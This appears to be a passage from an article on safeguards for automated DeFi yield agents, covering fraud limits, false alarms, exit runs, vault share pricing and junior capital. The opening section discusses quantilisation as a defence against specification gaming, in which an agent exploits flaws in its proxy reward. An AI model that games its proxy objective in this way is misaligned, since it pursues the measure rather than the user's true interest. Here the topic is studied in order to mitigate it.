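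The bound depends on the quality of the base distribution. If one operator opens ten fraudulent pools and quotes the highest rates in all of them, the whole top 10% is fraudulent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a similar limit for a similar agent, which has no meaningful guarantee when there are at least as many corrupted options as options above its threshold. Quantilisation therefore still needs an approved list of pools.

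MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. A yield agent that chose afresh every day, with a 10% chance of entering the fraud each time, would have a 96% chance of entering it within a month. Choosing once and holding, or spreading the money, would be safer.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Quantilisation gives the best guaranteed result when the proxy can understate the true value by only a limited amount. APY fits this condition fairly well, because what it leaves out is mostly losses. If the proxy can instead understate the true value without limit but overstate it by only a limited amount, either copying the base distribution or maximising the proxy has a better guarantee.

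Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, they beat agents that maximised the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantiliser that used the top 1% did much better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks. For savings, the equivalent of plain imitation would be a sensible default allocation, so a designer should check that quantilising improves on it.

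The developer also has to choose *q*. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering it seems to improve performance while raising risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A developer who moves from the top 10% to the top 1% might see higher yields for months before the first fraud.

### What the safeguards cost

The most visible cost is forgone yield, but it is smaller than quoted rates suggest. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise and 100 pools, a 5% cap per pool forces the agent to use the top 20 quotes, which average 7.1%, instead of the best one at 9.6%. The user's average return falls only from 5.1% to 4.6%, or $50 a year on $10,000. This is less than the 2.5-point gap in quotes because much of the best quote was luck.

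False alarms also cost money. If a monitor checks 20 markets every hour and one check in 1,000 is wrong, it will raise about 175 false alarms a year. In a $100 million vault with $5 million in each market, leaving one market for a day costs about $685 in interest at 5%. The false alarms would therefore cost about $120,000 a year, or 0.12 percentage points of yield. Leaving one failing market in time could save up to $5 million, so an automatic exit would be worthwhile even if it worked only once every 40 years. Frequent false alarms are a bigger problem if a person must approve each alert, because few people would keep reading them after the first hundred.

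The safeguard does more harm when many agents share a trigger. Imagine a healthy pool with $10 million supplied and $9 million borrowed, where 500 agents hold $10,000 each and leave once utilisation passes 95%. If 53 of them withdraw for unrelated reasons, utilisation crosses that line. The other 447 then try to leave, but the remaining cash covers only 47 of them, so the safeguard itself has caused a shortage. If the loans are sound, the higher interest rate should bring in repayments and new deposits. Giving agents different triggers would help, but every user would prefer the agent that leaves first.

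An exit program can also help some depositors at the expense of others in the same vault. Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* warns about "phantom interest", which a contract keeps recording on loans that nobody will repay. For example, a vault has 100 million shares at $1 each and $10 million in worthless loans. The loans accrue $2 million on paper, so the vault reports $102 million when it has only $90 million. If holders of half the shares leave at $1.02, they take $51 million, and the remaining holders have $39 million, or 78 cents a share.

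Morpho advises freezing the share price before moving money into idle cash, because that cash would otherwise pay for early exits at the inflated price. A freeze at $1 would leave depositors who exit later with 80 cents a share. Everybody would get 90 cents only if the vault recorded the loss before anyone left.

Finally, somebody else can agree to absorb losses before the lenders do, at a price. Chitra and colleagues calculate how much of this "junior capital" full protection requires. Chitra works at Gauntlet, which runs lending vaults and so has an interest in how the industry designs them. In one example, seven groups of borrowers can each borrow up to $1 million, but no more than $3 million between them at any time:

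| Who can borrow from where | Money for lending | Junior capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own pool | $7m | $1m | $8m |
| Every group can use all the money | $3m | $3m | $6m |
| Each group can use three of seven pools | $3.5m | $1.5m | $5m |

Separate pools leave a lot of money idle, while fully shared money lets one failed group drain everything. Partial sharing reduces the total.

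The savings on real lending patterns were mostly smaller. Chitra and colleagues used Morpho's historical data for three sets of markets and assumed that junior capital costs three times as much as lending capital. They found that partial sharing saved 8.2–34.5% compared with full sharing, but at most 1.5% compared with separate pools, so the paper's headline figure of 34.5% is of little use to lenders whose markets are already separate. Partial sharing coped better than separate pools with changes in demand in two of the three sets. In those two, it could have met borrowers' needs on all 15 later days tested, while separate pools could not have met them on any.

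Full protection is expensive when one group of borrowers dominates. In the markets associated with Resolv, the largest group accounted for about 85% of the combined peak debts. If the combined debt were $100 million, covering that group's complete failure would take about $85 million in junior capital. If the providers of that capital earned an extra 6% a year for the risk, the protection would cost $5.1 million a year, slightly more than the $5 million the lenders would earn at 5%. Capping the largest group's debt would make the protection cheaper, because the junior capital only has to cover the worst single failure.
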